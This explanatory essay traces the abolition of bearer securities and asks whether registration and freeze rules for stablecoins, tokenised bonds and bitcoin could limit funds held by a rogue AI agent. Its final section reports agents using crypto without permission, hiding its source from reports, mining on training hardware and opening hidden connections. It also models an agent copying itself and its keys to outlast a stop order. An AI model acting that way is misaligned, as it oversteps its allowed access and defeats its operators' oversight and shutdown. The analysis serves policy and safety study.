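Accounts of the BVI's crackdown on bearer shares differ. City AM's *Panama papers scandal* describes a 2005 ban on issuing them, while StAR's more detailed account describes two stages. Companies formed from 1 January 2005 had to lodge their bearer certificates with a custodian. Older companies did not have to do so until 2010, when they also generally lost the power to issue new ones.

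It is hard to tell from the leak whether the total number of bearer-share companies fell. ICIJ's figures, reported by the American broadcaster VOA, cover all the companies in the firm's files, whatever kind of shares they had. About 114,000 were in the BVI and 48,000 in Panama. The Bahamas and Seychelles came next, with between 15,000 and 16,000 each, and Britain had 148.

More than half of the companies were in the BVI, so even a small fraction of its clients would have been a lot of new business for Panama. One could measure the move by calculating the proportion of the firm's active companies in each place and year that had bearer shares. A raw count would be misleading because the whole firm was shrinking by the end. Its active companies peaked at almost 82,000 in 2009, according to ICIJ's *The growth*, and ICIJ's *40 years of offshore companies opening and closing* shows clients rapidly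 deactivating companies from that year on. The BVI's older companies came under the custody rule in 2010, just as this decline began, so the number with bearer shares would have fallen at about that time even if the rule had done nothing.

The BVI's two stages offer a better comparison. From 2005 to 2009, a company formed in December 2004 could leave its bearer shares with their owners, while one formed a month later had to hand them to a custodian. A researcher could check whether the newer companies used nominee shareholders more often. But the customers who cared most about secrecy would have gone to Panama after 2005, so those who still formed BVI companies were probably less secretive. The researcher would therefore have to count Panamanian companies too. Panama introduced a custody system in 2013, according to City AM, so it can't serve as a comparison without a custody rule from then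 on.

Even a perfect count from this leak would cover only one firm, which VOA ranks as the fifth-largest in its business. A client who took his bearer shares to a competitor, or sold his company and bought gold, would disappear from the files, and his disappearance would look like a success for the law.

### Buying an anonymous company

An evader loses little when bearer shares disappear if he can easily buy a company whose registered owner is a front. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how easy this was in a field experiment, *Global Shell Games* (2012). They posed as customers who wanted to set up a company confidentially and sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms that form companies, in 182 countries. International rules already required such firms to identify their customers.

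In 48 percent of replies, the firm didn't ask for proper proof of identity, and in 22 percent it asked for no identity documents at all. A criminal needs only one such firm, and if firms act independently, someone who gets ten replies has about a 92 percent chance of finding at least one that asks for no documents. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain.

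Findley, Nielson and Sharman also randomly varied details in the emails to see which ones changed the firms' behaviour. Mentioning the international rules made firms no more likely to follow them. Offering to pay extra for confidentiality made firms less likely to ask for certified documents.

The experiment measured how available the main substitute was in about 2011. It didn't test bearer shares, so its random variation can't show what happened when countries abolished them. The firms only had to answer an email, and some might have asked for a passport before taking the money. Several countries have tightened their rules on company ownership since then, so the percentages may be out of date.

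StAR did buy a British company that still had bearer warrants. The online forms took 45 minutes, the company was formed within a day, and the total cost was £515.95. The firm that sold it supplied a nominee director and a nominee secretary and never asked for identification. When the firm issued the warrants, it removed its own name from the share register without replacing it.

Britain's 2015 ban would have required the firm to put somebody's name on the share register, perhaps an employee's, so the police would have had someone to question. The customer would also have had to trust this nominee not to talk to the police or steal the company, which isn't necessary with a certificate in a safe. A nominee is therefore a worse way to hide ownership than a bearer share, but if the firm never learned its customer's real name, the police may get no further than the employee.

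### Deposits that moved between havens

The best-designed study of displacement is about bank accounts. In 2009 the G20 governments pressed tax havens to sign treaties requiring them to hand over bank information on request. Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman studied the results in *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (2014), using quarterly data from the Bank for International Settlements on how much money each country's residents held in each haven's banks.

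Each treaty applied to a pair of countries, and governments signed them at different times. If France signed a treaty with one haven in a particular quarter, Johannesen and Zucman could see whether French deposits there fell afterwards, compared with deposits in pairs that had no treaty. They controlled for the usual level of deposits in each pair and for changes that affected all pairs in the same quarter. Because their data covered many havens, they could also follow money from one to another.

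Deposits fell by about 11 percent after a treaty, but little of the money seems to have returned to the evaders' home countries. The results suggest that tax evaders mostly moved it to havens that had no treaty with their own country, so the least cooperative havens gained business from more cooperative ones.

The 11 percent figure should not be applied to bearer shares, because someone holding a certificate that will soon be void has a much stronger reason to act than a depositor affected by a treaty. A treaty of this kind leaves the account open and helps only a tax authority that already has a particular person to ask about, much as the states had said of the bond registers. Most depositors may have decided the risk was small and left their money where it was. The study does support the idea that people who want secrecy will move their holdings to another country before they give it up,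 as Mossack Fonseca's clients did.

The figures probably miss some of the displacement. Banking statistics assign a deposit to the country of its immediate owner. If a French resident puts his Swiss account in the name of a Panamanian company, recorded French deposits in Switzerland fall and Panamanian ones rise, although the money is still in Switzerland and he still controls it.

*Will We Ever Be Able to Track Offshore Wealth?*, by Jeanne Bomare and Ségal Le Guern Herry (2022), found that hidden wealth moved into a different kind of asset. It studied a stricter rule, under which banks automatically report foreign customers' accounts for the customers' own tax authorities to see. The rule covered bank accounts but not houses. After countries committed to it, companies from tax havens bought more property in Britain, and Bomare and Le Guern Herry estimate that roughly a quarter of the money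 that left the havens went into property. This is close to what the American states had predicted about gold and stamps.

Nobody can repeat these studies exactly for bearer securities. Banks report deposits and land registries record sales, but no agency knew who held the certificates. A researcher could instead check whether people turned to substitutes before the deadlines for converting the certificates, which were the end of 2013 in Belgium and February 2016 in Britain. If gold sales to private buyers, rentals of safe deposit boxes or the use of nominee shareholders rose in those countries just before the deadlines, and not in their neighbours, that would be good evidence that hidden holdings had moved. If there was no rise, holders might have declared their holdings, but they might also have bought substitutes abroad.

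## Extending registration rules to digital assets

Governments could abolish paper bearer securities because each one had an issuer that wanted something from the law, such as a tax exemption or the right to exist as a company. The issuer could keep a register if the law required it. Most holders also needed a bank, broker or custodian at some point, to collect interest or turn a large holding into money. Some digital assets have all these features, but bitcoin has no issuer, and its holders only sometimes need an intermediary.

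Most digital assets are entries on a blockchain, a usually public record of transfers that many computers maintain jointly. The record shows addresses, which are long strings of characters, instead of names. Anyone who has an address's private key, in effect a very long password, can transfer the assets at that address. Customers of an exchange usually leave their keys with the exchange, while people with self-hosted wallets (called "unhosted wallets" in many official documents) keep the keys themselves.

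A private key works a bit like a bearer certificate, since the network checks only whether the user has it. An owner could sell the assets by handing over the device that stores the key, and the blockchain would not record the sale. But unlike the seller of a paper bond, the seller might have kept a working copy, so a sensible buyer insists on a transfer to his own address. Sales of digital assets therefore usually leave a public trace, unlike private sales of bearer bonds.

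| Asset | Issuer that wants something from the law | Register of owners | Intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper bearer bond | Yes | None, but the law could require one | Usually needed to collect interest and repayment |
| Tokenised bond or share | Yes | Easy to require | Usually a transfer agent or custodian |
| Stablecoin issued by a company | Yes | Public list of addresses; the issuer knows only its direct customers | Exchanges, but private transfers don't need one |
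| Bitcoin | No | Public list of addresses, without names | Exchanges, but private transfers don't need one |
| Privacy coin | No | None that outsiders can read | Exchanges that still accept it |

### Tokenised bonds and shares

A tokenised bond is an ordinary bond with ownership represented by tokens on a blockchain. If it is in bearer form, its issuer should face the American tax penalties of 1982, as any other borrower would. The IRS does not appear to have ruled on whether a blockchain record counts as registered form. Under the existing tests, the answer probably depends on who controls the record.

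Suppose a company sells $10 million of twenty-year bonds as tokens, and a transfer agent keeps the official register. The transfer agent approves each buyer and can cancel and replace stolen tokens. This looks like an ordinary book-entry system that uses a blockchain.

Now suppose the company promises to pay whoever controls the tokens, and nobody approves transfers. The tax rules require the issuer or its agent to maintain the book-entry system, but here thousands of independent computers maintain it, and they are hardly the company's agents. The company's lawyers could reply that the IRS has never required a register to show the real owners, since it accepted the Depository Trust Company's records, which name only member firms. That is a reasonable argument, but relying on it would be a big risk. If the company lost, it would owe $2 million in excise tax and couldn't deduct its interest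 payments. A cautious company would therefore hire the transfer agent, even if Congress never passed a law about tokenised bonds.

FATF already prohibits new bearer share certificates and similar untraceable instruments. A share token that can move freely between self-hosted wallets arguably fits this description, while one that only approved holders can receive does not. The American ban of 2021 is less clear because it refers to a "certificate" in bearer form, and a court might decide that a token isn't one.

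Tokens can also prevent the off-register sales that endorsed paper certificates allowed, because a token's software can reject any transfer to someone whose identity has not been checked. FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) says that Hong Kong's monetary authority has considered a standard of this type, ERC-3643, for stablecoins. However, an approved holder can still act as a nominee for somebody else.

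### Stablecoins and the power to freeze

A stablecoin is a token designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. A typical issuer holds reserves and promises to redeem the token for ordinary money. Stablecoins were worth $316 billion in October 2025, about 8 percent of the value of what FATF calls virtual assets. Tokens backed by ordinary currency made up 95 percent of the stablecoin total, and nearly all of those were in dollars.

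In 2025 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, described stablecoins as bearer-like instruments, which fits how they circulate. The issuer sells mostly to exchanges and other large customers and checks who they are. After that, people can pass the tokens between self-hosted wallets without identifying themselves.

Stablecoins differ from bearer bonds, though, because the issuer can sometimes freeze them. They move through a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that the issuer usually writes and controls. If the program has a freeze function, the issuer can block an address so that the tokens there can't move, even though the user still has the key. The issuer can also destroy ("burn") tokens and issue new ones to someone else, which makes it possible to return stolen money without the thief's cooperation.

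The U.S. *GENIUS Act*, which became law on 18 July 2025, makes these powers compulsory. An approved issuer may issue payment stablecoins only if it has the technology to comply with any "lawful order" and does comply. Such an order can require the issuer to seize, freeze or burn tokens it has issued, or to prevent their transfer. The order must come from a court or an authorised federal agency, specify the tokens or accounts "with reasonable particularity", and be open to review or appeal.

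Congress made it a crime to knowingly take part in issuing a payment stablecoin in the United States without approval, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million for each violation, up to five years in prison, or both. From July 2028, exchanges and similar firms generally may not sell Americans a stablecoin from an unapproved issuer. Foreign issuers have a separate route, but they too must be able and willing to obey lawful orders.

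The act also bars companies from treating unapproved stablecoins as cash in their accounts, and brokers from accepting them as cash collateral for futures trades. These restrictions resemble the tax penalties on bearer bonds, since an issuer that avoids the rules ends up with a product that large customers don't want.

### Who has to identify the holder

Suppose an exchange buys $100,000 of stablecoins from the issuer and sells them to Ruth. She sends them to her self-hosted wallet and uses them to buy a car from Karim, who also has a self-hosted wallet. The issuer knows the exchange, and the exchange knows Ruth. Neither company has a record of Karim's name, but anyone can see the address where his tokens are.

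If a court has Karim's address, it can order the issuer to freeze the tokens without knowing who he is. A tax inspector who has only Karim's name will struggle to find his tokens, as with bearer bonds, because no list connects names to addresses. But an inspector who finds one of Karim's addresses can trace his transfers to and from it.

The main American rule on these duties is still a proposal, *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), from FinCEN and the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC. The law firm Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) explains that issuers would have to carry out due diligence and report suspicious activity only in the primary market, where they deal directly with customers. But they would have to be able to freeze tokens in the secondary market too, where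 Karim got his. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), FinCEN and OFAC describe the duty to block and reject transactions as mainly a matter of enforcing sanctions.

FinCEN and the banking agencies proposed separate rules on customer identification in June. Sanneh (2026) reported in *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* that the agencies provisionally rejected a "global" duty extending beyond an issuer's direct customers, calling it unfeasible.

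It is technically possible to require every holder of a stablecoin to be identified. FATF describes a Swiss financial institution that plans to issue a stablecoin in Swiss francs with an "allow list". The smart contract would permit transfers only between listed wallets, which could include self-hosted ones, and a bank or other regulated firm would verify each holder before adding the wallet. Identifying everyone who already holds a large stablecoin would be much harder than starting a new one this way, and many users would probably switch to another coin.

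Most issuers use a "deny list" instead, which lets every address transact except those they have blocked. They typically add an address when the police request it or the address appears on a sanctions list. FATF notes that a deny list is more reactive than an allow list, but that an allow list may drive away people who want privacy.

These American rules are incomplete. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a final rule on 21 October 2026 that takes effect on 18 January 2027. It covers reserves, redemption and licensing but leaves money laundering and sanctions to a separate rulemaking, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Final GENIUS Act Rule* (2026). In early November, Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026) still listed the FinCEN and OFAC standards and the identification rules as proposals.

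### Ways around a freeze

Criminals use stablecoins heavily even though issuers can freeze most of them. Chainalysis, a firm that traces blockchain transactions, estimated that stablecoins accounted for 84 percent of $154 billion in illicit transactions in 2025, or about $129 billion, as FATF reports. The estimate counts only addresses Chainalysis has connected to crime, so it probably misses much of the illicit activity in coins that are harder to trace. Court cases about bearer shares had a similar bias. Still, many criminals evidently think they can spend or exchange stablecoins before anyone freezes them, or that nobody will try.

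Launderers benefit from moving stolen assets quickly. After North Korean hackers stole almost $1.46 billion in February 2025, they moved the money through more than 125,000 wallets on Ethereum, a large public blockchain. North Korean launderers often wait until near the end of the process to convert stolen assets into stablecoins, which they then sell to informal brokers for ordinary money. The stablecoin issuer may have little time to act before the sale.

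Wrapped tokens create another gap. Someone locks a stablecoin in a smart contract on one blockchain, and another contract issues a token representing it on a second blockchain. The stablecoin's issuer can freeze the locked coins, but that would hurt everyone with a claim on them. It can't block one person's wrapped tokens if it doesn't control the contract that issued them. The locking contract resembles a nominee registered as the holder of bonds for thousands of investors, except that there may be no broker who knows who the token holders are.

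People can also move to a stablecoin without a freeze function. In mid-2025 an issuer froze tokens at addresses linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and FATF warns that this may encourage sanctioned Iranians to switch to coins such as DAI. Stablecoins backed by other virtual assets, like DAI, made up only about 3 percent of stablecoin activity, and those that rely on algorithms to stay stable made up 0.2 percent, so someone moving a very large sum might struggle to find enough buyers. But stricter freezing would give people a reason to use these coins more, just as the British Virgin Islands' rules on bearer shares sent some business to Panama.

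FATF's non-binding 2026 report recommends that governments consider requiring issuers to be able to freeze, burn and withdraw tokens, and to use allow lists or deny lists where the risks justify them.

### Stablecoins and the bearer-debt penalties

A stablecoin issuer that promises to pay a dollar for each token owes a debt in the everyday sense. The IRS does not appear to have decided whether the 1982 penalties for unregistered debt apply to this debt, and they would be poorly suited to it even if they did.

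The penalties exempt debts with a term of a year or less, and it isn't obvious whether they exempt a token that a customer can redeem tomorrow or keep for ten years. The excise tax depends on the number of years until maturity, and a stablecoin has no maturity date. An issuer with $1 billion of stablecoins would owe $10 million for every year the IRS decided to count, but the formula provides no way to determine the number of years.

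The other main penalty, loss of the interest deduction, would have no effect because the GENIUS Act prohibits issuers from paying interest on payment stablecoins. Holders could in theory lose the right to deduct a loss if the coin collapsed, but they would rarely have a gain on a coin designed to stay at one dollar. A clear IRS ruling would save issuers some worry, but a government can control them far more by threatening to revoke their licences than by imposing these tax penalties.

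### Bitcoin and privacy coins

Bearer bonds changed hands privately, while bitcoin transfers are public and permanent. The issuer of a bearer bond could refuse to pay if the law allowed, but a bitcoin is not a promise by anyone, so it has no issuer to refuse payment. A court can order the owner to hand over his key and punish him if he refuses, but it can't move or block the coins without the key.

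A government also can't threaten to withhold a tax deduction or a licence from bitcoin's issuer, since there isn't one. To require a register of names, it would have to put the duty on millions of individual holders, and those with something to hide would be the least likely to comply. That leaves intermediaries such as exchanges. An exchange wants a licence and a bank account, so a government can require it to identify customers and freeze their coins.

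FATF's rules for virtual assets apply mainly to exchanges and similar firms. These firms must collect information on the sender and recipient even when a customer transfers coins to or from a self-hosted wallet. FATF places no general duties on individuals who transfer coins directly to each other. Governments can go further, and some countries or exchanges limit transfers to self-hosted wallets, require proof of who owns the wallet, or prohibit such transfers.

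The effect of these rules depends on how often people need an exchange. A thief who wants to pay rent in ordinary money usually needs someone to convert his bitcoin, and investigators can watch his address on the public record until he tries, which is much easier than watching for a stolen bearer bond. But he can also sell the coins to an informal broker for cash, and he doesn't need to convert them at all if enough sellers accept them directly. FATF has found no reliable figures on how much people transfer without an intermediary, so the amount that exchanges miss is unknown.

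Privacy coins such as Monero also lack a public record that would let an outsider follow a payment from one person to another. An exchange can still identify a customer who buys them, but once the customer withdraws the coins, an investigator can see very little. A government that can neither freeze nor trace the coins is mostly limited to making them harder to buy, sell and spend.

### Bearer shares and privacy coins in one article

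Article 79 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) covers old and new anonymous assets. Most of the regulation, including this article, applies from 10 July 2027. The table shows the main dates.

| Date | Effect |
|---|---|
| 10 July 2027 | Companies may no longer issue bearer shares; banks, other financial institutions and crypto firms may no longer keep anonymous accounts or accounts that obscure transactions |
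| 10 July 2029 | Deadline for companies to convert existing bearer shares, immobilise them or deposit them with a financial institution; votes and dividends stop on the rest |
| 10 July 2030 | Cancellation of any bearer shares still outstanding, with a matching reduction in the company's capital |

The rules on bearer shares exempt companies with securities listed on a regulated market, and shares that investors hold through a central depository system. Holders who miss the 2029 deadline have a year without votes or dividends before they lose their shares, compared with two months in Britain. But Article 79 provides no compensation after cancellation, so heirs who find a certificate in 2031 may have to rely on remedies under national law, if any.

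Article 79 prohibits crypto accounts that hide who the customer is or make transactions harder to trace, "including through anonymity-enhancing coins". Owners of existing anonymous accounts must go through customer checks before using them again. The same rule covers anonymous savings books, which Austria abolished under pressure from FATF.

Article 79 has to treat bearer shares and privacy coins differently because only the shares have an issuer. A company can cancel a bearer share, leaving the holder with only a piece of paper. Nobody can cancel a privacy coin, so the article restricts the firms that keep accounts for customers. It doesn't prohibit people from holding such coins in a self-hosted wallet or giving them to someone else. Article 80 takes a similar approach to cash. From 2027, a business may not accept or pay more than €10,000 in cash for goods or services, but the limit does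 not apply between private individuals.

Some large exchanges acted before the deadline. Binance stopped listing Monero, citing regulatory alignment, and Kraken restricted access to similar privacy coins across the EU, according to Mondaq's *EU vs Crypto Anonymity*. Before many governments acted on bearer shares, banks had likewise made bearer-share companies less useful by refusing to open accounts for them. The exchanges' restrictions are less effective, though, because a company can do very little without a bank account, while the owner of a privacy coin can still spend it with anyone who accepts it.

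### The case for private wallets

Supporters of self-hosted wallets argue that people shouldn't need a company's permission to hold or spend their own money. An exchange can fail or lose its customers' coins to hackers, and a hostile government can order it to freeze a dissident's account. FATF itself notes that people in countries with weak currencies use stablecoins to store value, and some of them have good reasons not to trust local banks.

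A public blockchain also makes identification more intrusive than it was for bonds. Someone who learned a registered bondholder's name would find out about one investment. If Ruth pays a plumber from her wallet, he can look up the address and see its balance and every earlier payment. If hackers stole a government's list of names and wallet addresses, they could see the same information for everyone on it. That list would be far more useful to burglars than the list of bondholders that somebody once requested from Michigan.

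The strongest reply is that criminals benefit from the same protection. FATF finds that a significant proportion of illicit stablecoin transactions go through self-hosted wallets. But this doesn't show that criminals own a large proportion of self-hosted wallets, and nobody can calculate that share without reliable figures on ordinary use.

Keeping your own keys is also different from staying anonymous. In the Swiss plan, a verified person can keep her own keys, so the bank knows who she is but can't lose her coins. By contrast, the GENIUS Act's restrictions on issuing and selling stablecoins don't apply to direct transfers between individuals for lawful purposes, or to transactions through wallets that people control themselves. Issuers must still obey freezing orders, however. Karim can therefore remain unknown to the issuer, but a court can still have his tokens frozen.

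This is a better compromise for honest users than a full register of holders, because it affects only people whose addresses appear in an order. It works only for assets with an issuer, so it can't help with bitcoin or Monero. It also depends on getting the order right. Suppose Ruth had stolen the $100,000 before she bought Karim's car. In 1864 the Supreme Court let an innocent buyer of stolen bearer bonds keep them, even if he had been careless. But if a court freezes the tokens in Karim's wallet, he has neither the car nor usable money while he argues his case. The act guarantees that he or someone else can seek review of the order, but its provisions on lawful orders don't decide whether he or the victim gets the money.

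## What such rules would and would not deny an AI agent

The operator of an AI agent (the person or company that runs it) can normally cut off its access to money by changing a bank password, cancelling a card or switching off a server. But this doesn't bring back money the agent has already moved somewhere nobody can freeze it, such as a bitcoin address whose key the operator doesn't have. A copy of the agent that is running on another machine and still has the key can go on spending that money. Rules on registration and freezing can help only by reducing how much money reaches such places or how useful it is there.

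### What agents have done with money so far

Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, argue that agents with cryptocurrency can cause kinds of harm that agents with bank accounts can't. A bank can halt a payment, often reverse it, and freeze the account. On a public blockchain, usually nobody can do these things. In their example, an operator tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency however it sees fit, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The contract could go on taking victims' money after the operator had shut the agent down.

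They also want evaluators to treat access to cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability in itself, because an agent needs money to rent the machines it would copy itself to, and some tests of self-replication already check whether a model can set up a bitcoin wallet. They concede that their argument has gaps, since exchanges identify many users, some stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, and the users of a blockchain can occasionally agree to undo something. The last of these is too drastic a step for recovering $25,000. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) points out that halting one rogue contract in 2016, The DAO, took a contested change to the whole Ethereum network.

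Agents already spend real money, and many do it badly. Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, gave 12 models 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers and 76 research questions for which they could buy live data with a stablecoin. Three models passed 79 of the 80 payment tasks. Nine fell for a seller's trap at least once, mostly by paying the same charge twice or accepting a quote above the list price. Estimated waste ranged from $21 to about $71 per $100, although this includes the cost of poor research answers as well as money lost to sellers. Chen, Hsieh and Fu work for BlockRun, a vendor, so an independent repeat would be useful.

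Some mistakes have been much larger. An updated version of Marino and Juels' paper mentions Lobstar Wilde, an agent that meant to tip somebody $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. It also attributes a loss of about $100,000 by aixbt, a trading agent, to a command injection attack, in which someone slips instructions into an agent's input. That explanation is disputed. The agent's account posted that it "got baited", but an agent's description of what happened to it is weak evidence. Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* quotes someone affiliated with the project who said a hacker had got into a dashboard and queued two malicious replies.

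A few agents have used assets or equipment without permission. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI model was supposed to update a trading application and deploy contracts on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum whose tokens have no real value. OpenAI had not given it a funded wallet to pay the fees. The model searched for wallets whose recovery phrases (word lists that anyone can use to regenerate the key) were public, checked 362 addresses and spent the balance of one that had enough. According to Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto*, its reasoning described the funds as "effectively abandoned", and its final report omitted their source. OpenAI discovered this 91 days later, on 25 September, according to the dates in Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s agent ran out of crypto while completing a task*.

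ROME, an experimental agent from an Alibaba-linked laboratory, used graphics processors meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency, earning coins by doing computations for a blockchain. It also opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. Nobody had told it to do these things, and its task didn't require them. According to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*, the cloud provider's firewall flagged the activity, and the researchers thought it was a side effect of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful actions.

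Agents may also be able to steal larger sums. Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI Just Showed That AI Can Drain a Crypto Wallet… on Purpose*, reports that GPT-5.3-Codex drained vulnerable smart contracts 72 percent of the time in a test by OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm. The contracts in the test had known flaws, so we can't infer from this result how often the model would succeed against contracts in general.

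Nobody seems to have published a case of an agent hoarding assets to keep them from its operator. OpenAI's model spent worthless tokens on the job it had been given, and ROME's behavior looks more like an accident of training than a plan to save money. The closest thing to an agent with money beyond its operator's reach was designed that way. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer chip, and an agent running in one can generate a key that even the person who deployed it can't extract. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes Spore.fun, a system launched in 2024 on a blockchain that uses such chips. Its agents hold their own wallets, issue tokens to pay their running costs, and create successors.

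So the worry combines things that have happened separately: agents holding real money, acting without permission, concealing what they did and having keys that nobody else can access. These separate cases justify working out what a freeze would achieve, but they don't show how likely the full combination is.

### A stop order for $100,000

Suppose a small trading firm lets an agent manage $100,000, with $25,000 each in a bank account, a stablecoin, a tokenised bond and self-hosted bitcoin. The firm then notices trades it never approved and orders everything to stop.

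The example assumes that the agent has copied itself and its keys to a rented server that the firm can't find, since otherwise the firm could just switch it off. It also assumes that the firm kept no copy of the keys, that prices don't change and that transfers are free. The times in the table are guesses about a reasonably smooth case, and nobody has measured them.

| Asset | Who can stop it | Assumed time | Agent keeps if it does nothing | Agent keeps if it reacts at once |
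|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank balance | The bank, at its customer's request | 1 hour | $0 | $0 |
| Tokenised bond | The transfer agent that keeps the register | 1 day | $0 | $0 |
| Stablecoin | The issuer, on a lawful order | 3 days | $0 | $25,000 |
| Bitcoin | Nobody, unless the coins reach an exchange | No limit | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Total | | | $25,000 | $50,000 |

The bank account is the easiest, because the firm is the customer and can have the bank cancel the agent's password without going to court. The table assumes that the bank delays large payments to new recipients, so the agent can't empty the account in the first hour.

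The bond is registered in the firm's name, so the transfer agent can cancel the tokens and reissue them to the firm. Until that happens, the AI agent can sell only to a buyer the transfer agent has approved. In the table, the AI agent is assumed not to find one within a day.

The stablecoin is harder to freeze because the firm bought it through an exchange, so the issuer doesn't know the firm and may wait for a lawful order. The issuer might act faster if the police asked, but the agent needs only a few minutes to swap the coins for bitcoin. An order against the old address would then have no effect, and an order that followed the coins might freeze them in the hands of an innocent buyer.

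Nobody can block the bitcoin unless the agent tries to sell it through an exchange, and the agent can wait.

Registration and freeze powers still take $50,000 from a passive agent and $25,000 from a fast one. If the bond had been a bearer token that anyone could transfer, and the stablecoin had no freeze function, the agent would have kept $75,000 whether it reacted or not. The bond's issuer might have refused to pay, where the law allowed, but the agent could have sold the bond to somebody else first.

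Such rules would have taken nothing from an agent that bought bitcoin with the whole $100,000 on the previous Friday. OpenAI took 91 days to discover what its model had done, which was ample time to exchange any of these assets for bitcoin. How soon the operator notices will often matter more than how quickly an issuer can freeze the assets. The most useful precaution is for the operator to keep a copy of the bitcoin key, which costs little. With a copy, the firm could have tried to move the coins to a new address without anyone's permission.

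### Where an agent differs from a tax evader

Once a register gave a tax inspector the name of a bond's owner, the authorities could enforce ordinary law against that owner, who had a home, a bank account and reason to fear a court. An AI agent has none of these. If a register listed only "trading agent 7", a court would have no one to fine or question, so the rule has to require the name of a responsible principal, a person or company that answers for what the agent does.

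There is no agreement on who should answer for what an AI agent does. JPMorgan Chase's new terms, which take effect in January 2027, treat a customer who gives an agent access as having authorised everything it does, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the makers of AI should be liable for what they build. Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for a senior Treasury post, declined to take a position when a senator asked her who should answer for a rogue agent's transfer, FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* reports.

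The operator is the best choice for freezing assets, because it knows which accounts it gave the agent and can ask a bank or transfer agent to freeze them the same day. A developer with millions of customers wouldn't know which wallet belonged to which agent, though making the developer liable might still encourage it to build safer models. The choice matters less once an agent has lost its principal. If the operator dies and the agent keeps running in a sealed chip, the register lists a dead person.

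Keys also differ from paper certificates in that they can be copied. Police who seize a bearer certificate end the holder's control of it, but police who seize a server may have found only one of several copies of the key. Copying can also help the operator, as with the bitcoin in the example. A deployer who keeps the key in a sealed chip gives up this advantage, the only one that keys have over certificates. If the chip's owner switches it off, the agent can't spend the money, but perhaps nobody else can either.

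The penalties that ended bearer bonds don't apply well to AI agents. Tax penalties could still discourage a company from issuing bearer tokens, and an agent can't hold a bearer bond that nobody has issued. But they have no effect on bitcoin, which has no issuer. Threatening holders with the loss of their shares, as Britain, Switzerland and Belgium did, also requires an issuer, and would work on an agent only by making the asset worthless. An operator can be threatened with a fine, but one that has already lost control of its agent may be unable to comply, so any penalty has to apply earlier, when the operator decides what the agent may hold.

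Finally, an agent can pay a person to hold assets for it. This is the nominee problem again, though an agent might be able to hire helpers on a scale that few human evaders could manage. Marino and Juels argue that smart contracts make it easier to recruit accomplices, because payment is automatic once the work is done and neither side has to trust the other. Their argument is good for jobs the contract can check, but weaker for custody. If the helper keeps $25,000 in his own bank account, no smart contract can stop him from spending it, and the agent can't take him to court. The helper also has a name and an address, so investigators can question him and freeze his account.

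### Whether the agent could use what it kept

An agent with $25,000 in bitcoin still needs a computer to run on, and whoever runs that computer can turn it off. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, call it a misconception that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. They distinguish an agent's ability to make its own decisions from its ability to resist shutdown. A wallet provides neither, and only lets the agent make payments without a human approving each one. Juels is an author of both this survey and the earlier warning. The two are compatible because the warning is most serious for agents that run on decentralised machines.

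If every seller of computing power insisted on a traceable payment from an identified customer, the agent's bitcoin would do little to keep it running. But some sellers of AI models and cloud services already take cryptocurrency, according to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026). People also rent out their own graphics processors through online networks. Allen and colleagues think these networks are likely to be cheaper than ordinary cloud services for small jobs, including running a trained model. Slow connections between the machines make the networks much less suitable for training very large models. This market therefore looks adequate for keeping an agent running but poor for building a better successor.

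If a suitable processor costs $2 an hour, an illustrative price, $25,000 would run one continuously for about 17 months. An agent that needed eight processors could run for 65 days on $25,000, or 130 days on $50,000. Freezing the stablecoin in time would therefore halve how long the agent could run on its savings.

The agent's access to a model and a machine matters at least as much as its money. If it depends on a company's closed model, it has to keep buying access from that company or a reseller, and the company can close the account. If it runs on a model whose weights anyone can download, it needs only a machine, and it might not have to pay for one, as ROME's use of its developers' processors suggests.

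The other reply is that unfreezable assets become harder to spend as their markets shrink. If more exchanges drop privacy coins, for example, an agent that had to sell through an informal broker might get a lower price. A shrinking market restricts large sums more than small ones. Someone trying to sell $50 million of an obscure coin may not find enough buyers, but an agent paying $48 a day for a processor needs only one seller who accepts the coin. The argument is also weak for bitcoin, which still has a large and legal market. As with earlier bans, restrictions on one asset will push some users into another.

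### Refusing payment, limiting wallets and regulating issuers

Governments and companies could try to limit an agent's money when it spends, when it receives the money or when somebody creates the asset.

| Option | What it reaches | What it misses | Cost to lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers of computing power refuse untraceable payment | Any agent that has to buy machines or model access, whatever it holds | Sellers who don't comply, stolen computing power, human helpers who pay | Customers lose a private way to pay, and some have no other |
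| Wallet rules for agents | Money that an operator gives an agent | Wallets the agent sets up itself, operators who ignore the rule | Delays, approvals and set-up work |
| Freeze and registration duties for issuers | Stablecoins, tokenised bonds and shares | Bitcoin, privacy coins, coins the agent has already swapped | Mistaken freezes and less privacy for every holder |

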